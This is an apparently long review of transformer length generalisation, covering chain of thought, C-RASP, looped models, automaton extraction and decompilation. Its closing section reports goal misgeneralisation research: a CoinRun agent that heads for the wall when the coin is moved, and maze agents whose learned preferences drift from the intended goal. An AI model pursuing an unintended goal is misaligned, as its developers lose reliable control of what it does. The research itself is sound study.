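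To use one of the computable bounds, a developer would also need an upper limit on the complexity of the right rule. For a formal language, the developer can get that limit by writing a program for the language. Nobody has written a program for honesty or for harmless advice, so the developer has no value of c to put into the formula.

Limiting input length avoids part of the problem. If a system accepts at most 100,000 symbols, its developer can train and test it at that length and does not need a theorem about longer strings. Random tests can still miss rare failures.

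## Tests on step-by-step reasoning and pretrained language models

Researchers developed the theory of length generalisation for small transformers that learn one task and answer in a single pass. The language models people use are pretrained on a vast amount of text and can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Either difference might make the limits irrelevant in practice.

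### What written steps add

A transformer carries out one step per layer in a single pass, so the number of successive steps is fixed regardless of the input's length. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can simulate such a pass, so a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. A chain of thought removes this limit because the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next. A thousand tokens allow a thousand successive passes, and the text serves as memory. With enough steps, the model can compute anything a Turing machine can by writing down the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol it writes at every step.

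In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues ask how much of the expressivity gained from chain of thought survives if the model must also generalise to longer chains than it saw in training. Their analysis uses C-RASP, the counting language for predicting where transformers generalise. They prove that if a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem using a fixed alphabet, then the problem is in TC⁰, however long the chain is.

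The proof again splits the work between a sender, who has the input, and a receiver, who writes the chain of thought. Apart from the last few symbols, a C-RASP program uses the input only through counts, so the sender needs to send only the counts. With three counts and an input of 1,000 symbols, there are at most 1,001³ (about a billion) different messages, compared with 2^1000 possible inputs of 0s and 1s. Everything the receiver writes, including the final answer, depends only on the message. A TC⁰ circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the answer in a table with one entry per message. Filling in the table might take enormous effort, but that does not affect the circuit's size.

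On any problem outside TC⁰, the idealised learner of Huang and colleagues will therefore keep failing if the test inputs grow fast enough compared with the training inputs. The theorem does not imply that the learner must fail on inputs twice as long as those it was trained on.

A chain of thought can help even on problems inside TC⁰ if it has a suitable format. No C-RASP program computes parity directly, but one can do so with a chain of thought. The model writes E for "even" and then alternates between O and E until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes E O E O, and the last letter gives the answer, "odd". The program only has to compare the number of letters with the number of 1s. A more obvious format records the parity after every input symbol, which forces the model to find its place in the input at each step. Kraus and colleagues trained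 transformers with 25 million parameters on strings of up to 30 symbols. The models generalised to 60 symbols with the alternating format but not with the more obvious one.

### Copying and finding the latest value

A model that simulates a Turing machine has to look up the contents of tape cells that the machine may have last visited long ago. With a fixed alphabet, many cells look alike, so the model confuses them, as it confuses positions when it copies a string with repeated symbols. If the machine has written to a cell several times, the model must also find the latest value. No C-RASP program can tell similar cells apart or find the latest value for inputs of every length.

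To solve the first problem, Kraus and colleagues give every cell its own marker token, which appears nowhere else in the input. For the second, the chain of thought records changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts with a, and the log for its marker then reads a→b, b→a, a→c. The current value is the one with a balance of 1:

| Value | At the start | Changes to it | Changes from it | Balance |
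|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A plain list of the values written, b, a, c, contains one of each, so counting could not reveal that c came last.

A chain of thought that uses markers and a log of changes can simulate any Turing machine, and an idealised learner provably generalises to longer runs. Each step of a one-tape machine takes four tokens. The number of markers has to grow with the problem, while a real model's vocabulary is fixed. But a real model's context window is also limited, and a window of N tokens needs only N/2 markers. Each training example starts from a random marker, so that short examples together cover all the markers.

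The researchers tested the method on two tasks that probably lie outside TC⁰: evaluating formulas made of "and", "or" and "not", and tracking five objects as pairs swap places. Markers improved length generalisation on both. On the swapping task, models with markers generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and further with the log of changes. These results come from the best three runs for each format. When the researchers raised the training length on the swapping task from 30 to 50, only one run generalised, and they suspect the others needed more training.

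They also tried the formats as prompts for three pretrained models: Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The markers were ordinary numbers. Accuracy generally rose on both tasks, with the largest gains on longer inputs. In the formula task, however, the markers also gave the order for evaluating the parts, so some of the gain may come from the model having less parsing to do. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a piece of code without writing out any reasoning. All three did much better when a comment beside each assignment gave both the old and the new value.

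### Repeating layers instead of writing

Looped transformers take extra steps by running the same block of layers repeatedly. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained such models on tasks solvable by repeating a simple RASP-L operation enough times. For example, the model can copy a string by shifting it one place per repetition, and it can compute parity by shifting the input and combining one more symbol with a running result each time.

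Binary addition takes one repetition more than the number of digits. In each, the model adds the digits without carrying and moves the carries one place to the left. For 11 + 01, which is 3 + 1, this gives:

| Repetition | Sum without carries | Carries, moved left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 00 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |

The training data contained only questions, answers and the number of repetitions each question needed. Because examples of different lengths stop after different numbers of repetitions, the block has to learn a step that works at any point in the sequence. After training on inputs of fewer than 20 digits, the model was nearly perfect at parity on inputs of more than 40. It was also almost perfect at copying and addition on inputs ten symbols longer than those in training, where ordinary transformers failed.

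Training requires knowing how many steps each example needs, which is easy for addition but not for most questions people ask. Once trained, the model can use the answer from the repetition where its confidence is highest. Fan and colleagues found that this worked well on single inputs for copying and addition, where the output stays the same once it is right, but less well on tasks where the output keeps changing.

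The method also breaks down at greater lengths. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained looped models on inputs of up to 12 symbols that described a route through a network of facts. On inputs of 30 symbols, one model found the right next fact only 5.5 per cent of the time between steps 12 and 19. When the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the same part from a run on the first 20 symbols, the figure rose to 83.6 per cent, so the longer input had corrupted that state. The models rarely recovered from an error, so their chance of finishing correctly fell with every extra step.

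Liang and colleagues also found that a correct answer on a long input does not prove that the model worked through every step. In one task, each step multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the last two inputs are 10 and 5, a starting value s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, so the remainder is 6 whatever s was. A model can therefore ignore everything before those two inputs. On tasks that allow such shortcuts, models often generalised to longer inputs even though the researchers could not find many of the earlier values in the models' internal states.

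### Which limits rest on conjectures

Some of these limits are theorems, and others depend on unproven separations between classes of problems. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits that use two-input gates and have depth logarithmic in the input length. It contains TC⁰, and most experts believe it is larger.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| A transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰ | Proved, if numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with input length |
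| With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine | Proved |
| A C-RASP chain of thought over a fixed alphabet solves only problems in TC⁰ | Proved |
| No C-RASP program can copy strings with repeats or find the latest value at every length | Proved |
| Without a chain of thought, no transformer can evaluate formulas or track five swapped objects at every length | Assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
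| Without a chain of thought, no transformer can decide for every network whether two points are connected | Assumes a similar separation |
| Transformers fail on longer inputs when a task has no C-RASP program | Mainly experiments |

Some computable problems provably lie outside TC⁰, so transformers do have a limit. Showing that particular everyday problems exceed that limit requires the conjectures. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the theorem of Kraus and colleagues would still hold, but it would no longer be evidence that transformers can't evaluate formulas or track swaps.

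None of these limits depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, which also refuted its strong form, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not settle whether a constant-depth circuit can evaluate every formula. The earlier result that finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard does not depend on the hypothesis either.

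### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

Pretraining might give a model abilities that a small transformer cannot learn from a single task. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two basic operations. In retrieval, the model sees a string and a query symbol, and must name the symbol next to the query's first, last or only occurrence. In copying, it must repeat a string forwards or backwards. Changing the direction does not affect whether a C-RASP program exists.

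The pretrained models tested were Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion. They were given strings of 10 to 50 symbols, with a few worked examples in each prompt. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was also fine-tuned on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested on inputs of 101 to 200.

| Task | C-RASP program | Llama and Qwen, without fine-tuning | GPT-2, fine-tuned, on longer inputs |
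|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the only occurrence | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | No | Poor | Makes errors |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | Fairly good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copying with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Makes errors |

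The theory predicted the results badly for models that had not been fine-tuned. They did poorly at finding the neighbour of the first occurrence, which the theory classes as safe, and copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, which it classes as unsafe. They also favoured the forward direction, although the theory treats both directions alike. The researchers attribute this preference to ordinary text, where models get much more practice at finding an earlier passage and continuing it than at working backwards. The parts of the network that copy forwards were stronger than those that copy backwards, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the backward-copying parts.

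After fine-tuning, the difference between directions largely disappeared, and all the results matched the theory. These results strongly support C-RASP in a pretrained model, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model and only from runs that fitted the training data.

The success at copying with repeats also had limits. The researchers asked the Llama and Qwen models to copy randomised filler text of about 500 tokens and examined the nearly complete copies. These looked right apart from occasional errors, almost all of which began at an ambiguous token, one followed by different tokens elsewhere in the text, as the theory predicts. The models made no errors on extracts from recent scientific papers, where meaning helps to show what comes next. The title of a later paper, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), suggests that copying remains difficult for newer models.

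Such slips matter when the text has no meaning to guide the model, as with DNA sequences or the long codes that identify versions of a program. In one practical test, Llama models reproduced a list of these codes almost perfectly in the original order but did worse in reverse order.

#### A wider set of tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares seven theories, including C-RASP and TC⁰, on a larger set of tasks. For small transformers tested at up to eight times the training length, predictions based on C-RASP were right for 13 of 16 task settings, and those based on TC⁰ for 8. One of C-RASP's wrong predictions concerns the latest-value problem. It predicts that models will fail when they must find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return what followed it, but 5 of 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding succeeded. C-RASP models attention as a plain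 average that cannot be directed to a matching symbol, whereas a real transformer can direct its attention this way.

The researchers then tested five large pretrained models with their reasoning turned off. C-RASP correctly predicted 12 of 17 outcomes and TC⁰ predicted 4. This is weak evidence for C-RASP, because the models failed in 15 of the 17 settings, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than any of the seven theories. The large models even failed the majority task on long inputs, though small transformers learn it easily when trained on it. With its reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the settings at sizes up to 128. The exceptions were binary addition, one of the retrieval tasks and matching brackets, where the required answer format probably caused the failure.

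### The Chomsky hierarchy in words

The 2022 experiments trained a separate network for each task. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead describe automata in words and ask pretrained models to simulate them. Their benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks from all levels of the hierarchy. A typical question gives the rules of a machine and an input string, and asks for the number of steps, the final state and how many symbols the machine has marked. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

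They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the strongest. It divides context-free tasks into deterministic ones, in which the machine never has a choice of moves, and nondeterministic ones.

| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, nondeterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
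| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |

Dong and colleagues' scores do not support their conclusion that performance strictly follows the hierarchy. All five models did best, or equal best, on regular or nondeterministic context-free tasks, but GPT-5 was three times as accurate at the highest level as on deterministic context-free tasks. A likely reason is that each question concerns one run of a machine on one short input. Ten steps of a Turing machine need not be harder to follow than ten steps of a finite-state automaton, even though the Turing machine can do far more in general.

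Flawed questions may also explain some low scores. The paper's sample task, a machine that recognises palindromes, gives two moves for the same state and symbol and relies on comments to indicate which applies. The number of steps depends on which move is used.

The researchers used DeepSeek V3.1 to judge why models went wrong. According to its assessment, the models usually interpreted the terms of the question correctly but misapplied the rules, often because they lost track of the machine's state. Accuracy fell as inputs grew longer. An ordinary program solved each task in less than a millisecond, while most models took between ten seconds and several minutes.

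Repeated attempts helped mainly when a checker could pick out a correct answer. DeepSeek V3.1 answered 12.5 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. With 32 attempts per question, it reached 39.1 per cent with a perfect checker but only 17.4 per cent by majority vote. Dong and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that reaching 90 per cent would take more than 10,000 attempts per question, even with the checker.

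### Newer models and hard mathematics

Models from 2026 show a similar decline on longer problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports tests in which models had to decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and six other models were almost perfect when the answer took only a few steps of deduction. Most declined sharply beyond ten steps, and several approached the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although the inputs were far shorter than the models could accept. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic versions of the tasks, but their scores fell steeply as the tasks became harder. That study limited most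 answers to 16,000 tokens, so some models may have reached the limit before they finished reasoning. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

In the same year, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

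The two kinds of evidence are compatible because finding a method is a different task from carrying out its steps many times. A program for parity takes only a few lines, whatever the length of the string. A model can write that program and run it to get the right answer for a million symbols. To work through the same symbols in text, it would have to avoid a mistake at every step. The failures above occurred in models that had to produce the whole computation themselves.

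They also differ in how answers can be checked. A search for a proof needs only one correct attempt, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject any number of failed ones. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture had been formalised in Lean a day after the models found it. With DeepSeek V3.1, selecting from the same 32 attempts with a checker gave more than twice the score of selecting by vote.

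A model can also carry out long reasoning in stretches of familiar length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that stop at intervals to summarise their work and continue from the summary. On Sudoku puzzles, each stretch of reasoning stayed about as long as those in training, while the total length varied by orders of magnitude. The paper calls this significantly simpler than length generalisation. This approach avoids the theoretical obstacle, provided that a summary of limited length can hold everything the model still needs.

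Veitsman and colleagues suggest that models use external tools for tasks such as exact copying, as they already do for arithmetic. This works only if the tool receives the right input. A model that retypes a long identification code into a program can make the copying error the tool was meant to prevent, so the program should read the code directly from the original file. The model must also recognise when a task is long enough to need a tool, and a high score on difficult mathematics does not show that it will.

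## Reading the learned algorithm from the network

Most of the experiments so far judged a network by its outputs on a finite set of inputs, which leaves infinitely many longer strings untested. A faithful description of the network's algorithm would cover those strings too. Suppose a network follows a certain four-state automaton. A short calculation can establish whether that automaton agrees with the two-state automaton for parity on strings of every length, which no amount of testing can do. The calculation is short because the two machines can reach at most eight pairs of states together. But the result applies to the network only if the automaton describes the network correctly, and that is also hard to establish because the set of inputs is infinite.

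### Inside the 2022 networks

Delétang and colleagues examined the internal states of some networks that had passed their length tests. In an RNN trained on parity, the hidden states fell into four clusters, although two would be enough. The researchers describe each cluster as a combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read, but they also suggest that the network tracks the parity of the 0s as well as the 1s. These descriptions correspond to different automata, because on the second of two consecutive 0s, a network that remembers the last symbol stays in the same cluster, while one that tracks the parity of the 0s moves to another. Both automata have four states and give the right answer at every length, so the number of clusters does not determine which one the network follows.

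The Stack-RNN used its stack much as a programmer would. When reversing a string, it pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed the latest result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. In between, it handled numbers and operators without using the stack. On parity, which needs no stack, it never pushed anything.

The Tape-RNN was harder to read. Given aaba to duplicate, it wrote to the tape for five steps. At the sixth step it mixed a jump with a write to copy the string, and at the seventh it jumped back. It then waited until it had to produce the output. Delétang and colleagues call these mechanisms "indicative" of the correct algorithms. The word is fair, because plots of a few runs do not yet give a complete set of rules for working out the network's answer on a string of 10,000 symbols.

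### Extracting automata

Researchers have tried to obtain such rules from recurrent networks since the 1990s. In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the range of each hidden value into equal intervals, treated each box this produced as a state, and traced how the network moved between boxes. Even two intervals for each of 50 hidden values give 2^50 boxes, about a quadrillion. Others grouped the network's observed states into clusters. Both methods fix the division in advance and cannot correct it if it is too coarse.

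Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, refined the division during extraction. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton from a teacher. The teacher must answer two kinds of question:

- Does a given string belong to the language?
- Is a proposed automaton exactly right, and if not, on which string does it fail?

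A trained network can answer the first question by classifying the string. The second is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by dividing the network's hidden states into regions and exploring them in parallel with the proposed automaton.

Suppose there is only one region so far, and the proposed automaton has the states "even" and "odd". The empty string and the string 1 lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. The researchers run the network on both strings. If the network agrees with the automaton, accepting one string and rejecting the other, the region is too coarse and they split it. Otherwise the automaton is wrong about at least one of the strings, and they give that string to L* as a counterexample. When two states differ only in what they do with later symbols, the researchers add a suitable ending to both strings before running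 the network.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network, because the network has classified the string. But the search can end too early, with an automaton that matches the regions but not the network. In 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, the method recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. In one experiment, it returned a two-state automaton that fitted the network badly.

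The method was especially good at exposing networks that only seemed to have learned their task. One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new error in 400 seconds. However, the method failed to extract an accurate automaton from this network. The last one it produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

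Later work extended the approach. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) covers networks that output a number, and counts a string as a counterexample only if the network's and automaton's outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a property that all accepted strings should have, and alternates between learning an automaton and checking it against that property. This found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling or extracting a complete automaton before checking it. Loops in the automaton often revealed a family of related errors at once.

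*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automatically converts recurrent networks into Python programs. The method looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its parameters, and then tries to read its hidden states as bits or whole numbers. In a network that added binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. For whole numbers, the method looks for values that lie on an evenly spaced grid, such as 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, which equal 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then searches for short formulas that connect one step to the next.

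The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, could not solve from examples. The researchers had kept only tasks on which a network reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the method failed on almost half of the apparently perfect networks.

### Automata from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it passes from one symbol to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the activations just before the output layer. If a transformer recognises a regular language, these activations must contain the information that the state of an automaton for that language would provide. The researchers extracted Moore machines, automata that give each state an output label, from one-layer transformers trained on strings of 32 symbols and tested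 on strings of 100.

For six languages other than parity, the method recovered the correct machine in 17 of 18 runs. It also recovered the parity machine in two of three runs, although those transformers had not learned parity. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and were no better than chance near the end of the test strings. The search had probably compared the machine and the network only on strings short enough for the network to get right. Anyone relying on the extracted machine would have wrongly concluded that the transformer computed parity at every length.

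In another experiment, extraction correctly identified a fault. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, and for some of the transformers the valid strings were those made up entirely of 1s. The machines extracted from these transformers matched their behaviour perfectly and had no state for strings that had already broken the rule. A common test can miss this fault. In that test, the network marks which symbols may come next, and the string is rejected at the first symbol marked as invalid. The network's later predictions don't affect its score, so it can score perfectly without learning the language.

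#### Limits on certification

For some idealised networks, no general method can check whether an extracted automaton is equivalent to the network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model and a probabilistic automaton assign the same probabilities to all strings. Their proof covers networks that use exact fractions and ReLU, a common activation function. Such networks can imitate any Turing machine, so a general equivalence test could solve problems that no algorithm can solve.

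Real networks have limited precision, so they have finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle. But a network with 50 hidden values of 16 bits each can have up to 2^800 states, far too many to check one by one.

More encouragingly, Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that if the network's probabilities over all strings add up to 1, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to any one string. It can go through the strings until those that remain are too improbable to matter. Very long strings nearly always fall into that remainder, so the network and the automaton can be close by this measure and still behave quite differently on long strings.

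### Decompiling a transformer

C-RASP predicts which tasks transformers generalise on, but that does not prove that trained transformers contain C-RASP programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (February 2026) tests this directly by translating trained networks into a dialect of RASP, a programming language modelled on the transformer.

The researchers first rewrite the transformer as a program. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so they can expand the total and give every route through the network its own variable. The first variables record the symbol at each position and the position itself. Each attention head becomes a set of lines that select positions and average the information there. The rewriting is exact if layer normalisation, which rescales the activations according to their size, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation.

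The resulting program is usually far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the program from a one-layer transformer with four heads had 56 lines, and the program from a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer had 16,201,616.

The second step finds a small part of the program that is enough to reproduce the network's predictions. The researchers replace the information on a route with a constant. If this hardly changes the network's predictions, they remove the route. An optimisation procedure does this for many routes at once, starting with large groups so that it never has to write out the full program. The researchers then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "select positions with the same symbol". They count the decompilation as successful if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, the program's predictions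 match the network's at every scored position. For both transformers that found the most frequent symbol, the final program has three lines, which compute the share of each symbol and choose the largest.

#### A recovered program for nested brackets

Another program comes from a transformer trained on brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. The network must mark every symbol that may come next. Its program has four lines:

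1. Compute the shares of a's, b's and start markers among the symbols so far.
2. Apply a threshold function to these shares.
3. Use the results as scores for a, b and the end of the string.
4. Allow each option whose score is positive.

In the second line, an a may come next if the number of a's minus the number of b's is less than 4. A b may come next if there are more a's than b's, and the string may end if the two numbers are equal. The table shows how this works.

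| String so far | a's minus b's | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | a or the end |
| a | 1 | a or b |
| aaaa | 4 | b |
| aaaab | 3 | a or b |
| aaaabbbb | 0 | a or the end |

Attention gives the network each symbol's share of the input instead of its count, so the network needs a unit for converting shares into counts. The start marker provides one because it occurs exactly once. If the share of a's exceeds the share of b's by four times the marker's share, there are four more a's than b's, and the brackets are four deep. With exact arithmetic, this rule works at every length, but in a real network, rounding will hide the difference between three and four levels once the input is long enough.

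The threshold rule is also partly an interpretation, because the second line is still a learned function and the researchers inferred what it does from its outputs on 11 sample inputs.

#### How often it worked

For each task, the researchers selected the transformer that generalised best from training strings of up to 50 symbols to strings of up to 150.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Number of tasks | Simple program found |
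|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The pattern supports the idea that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a simple program, but it is less consistent across random seeds. The researchers trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. At least three networks yielded a simple program but did not generalise, and at least three others generalised without yielding one.

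Some of the failures may also come from how the researchers measured success. A program had to match the network on strings of up to 150 symbols, including lengths at which a failing network's answers are erratic. The researchers therefore took six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but did badly on the longest strings, and required a match only up to length 50. They could then decompile three of the networks but not the other three, so bad behaviour on long strings does not explain every failure.

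Transformers trained on five of the languages generalised, but decompiling them yielded no program. In one of these languages, the last symbol, ignoring one neutral letter, must be of a certain kind. C-RASP cannot express this language, and earlier transformers failed on longer strings, but the transformer trained here scored 100 per cent on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The researchers suspect that their random test strings were too easy. The failed decompilation is consistent with that suspicion but does not confirm it, because decompilation also failed for the other four languages.

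### Comparing two networks

Two networks can perform the same task with different algorithms. For example, the decompilation recovered different programs from transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. One program tracks sequences of three symbols, and another uses only attention.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They treat two descriptions as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To apply this definition, they make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how closely a linear transformation can map one network's internal activations onto another's.

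If two networks use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other's variants about as much as its own. Let p be the proportion of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant. The score is

1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 if p is a half and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They built transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two relied on counting, with 100 variants of each. Pairs of variants of the same algorithm scored high, pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01.

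They then compared pretrained language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one mechanism for this task and that Pythia models, a family from the research group EleutherAI, share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that computes the answer in the same way.

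The method requires knowing which parts of a network can change without affecting the task, and for the language models this knowledge came from the earlier studies. It also defines equivalence for a particular set of inputs, so two models that process ordinary sentences in the same way might still differ on an unusual request. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit the same network mechanism, and several mechanisms can fit the same algorithm.

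### A measure of complexity

Singular learning theory offers a way to distinguish some networks that perform equally well but compute their outputs differently. It uses the local learning coefficient λ, the measure of complexity in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' comparison of simple and accurate solutions. The coefficient comes from the total weight that a Bayesian learner gives to parameter settings near a solution u. With n examples, this weight is

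Z = ∫ e^(−nℓ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where w runs over the nearby settings, ℓ(w) is the average loss and φ(w) is the weight each setting had before training. For large n and apart from smaller terms,

−ln Z = nℓ(u) + λ ln n.

Consider two networks, each with a single parameter w, one with loss w² and the other with loss w⁴. Both fit perfectly at w = 0, but the second loss is flatter there, so more settings are nearly as good. As n grows, Z shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for the first and n^(−1/4) for the second, so λ is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. With 10,000 examples, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so if all settings had equal weight before training, the learner gives about ten times as much weight to the flatter solution. That solution is simpler in the sense that it works with a less precise value of w.

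Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network without describing its algorithm. The estimate could reveal a change in the network's internal solution that barely affects its loss. But two different algorithms can have the same λ, so the estimate does not identify the algorithm. The coefficient also depends on the data distribution, so a value estimated on training data does not directly predict behaviour after a distribution shift.

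### From small networks to language models

Nobody has shown how to obtain a complete and faithful description of a current language model. The decompiled transformers had at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. They also used GPT-2-style positional encodings, which most modern language models have replaced. By the study's formula for program length, even the smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, would decompile to about 6 × 10³² lines of code before pruning. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it helps only if a short program can reproduce the model's behaviour.

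The researchers consider this unlikely for a whole language model, because its training data are varied. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise expect learned algorithms to behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. The pruned programs are also only approximate. A program that matches a network on 90 per cent of inputs is useful for finding out how the network copies a string, but it could miss safety failures, which may occur on far fewer than one input in ten.

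Individual parts of a language model may be easier to describe than the whole. The program recovered for copying strings without repeats uses the look-up shortcut that Zhou and colleagues had predicted. Other researchers have found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. An exact description of an induction head would still not explain when the rest of the model uses or overrides its output.

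## How safety training generalises in language models

Formal results about transformers mostly concern abilities, such as copying a string or tracking the state of a machine, whereas safety training mainly concerns propensities. A language model that can refuse a harmful request can usually also comply with it, and training has to determine which it does, including in situations its developers never thought of.

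### Goals in mazes

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The standard example, from the early 2020s, is an agent trained to collect a coin in the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so reaching the wall and collecting the coin earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still skilfully reached the wall. The experiment showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but did not provide a way to predict when this will happen.

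Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained small networks to move through mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training and 96 had two, usually with a different goal in the second. The agents saw only one object at a time during training, so they had not been trained to choose between objects. The researchers then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, some with colours and shapes that had not appeared in training.

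Their choices were consistent all the same. Brown and Young gave each object a score s and modelled the probability that an agent prefers object A to object B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C just as often, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

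Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The agents also kept some of their preference for the features of their first goal after a second stage of training that did not reward those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents developed a stronger preference for it and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences.

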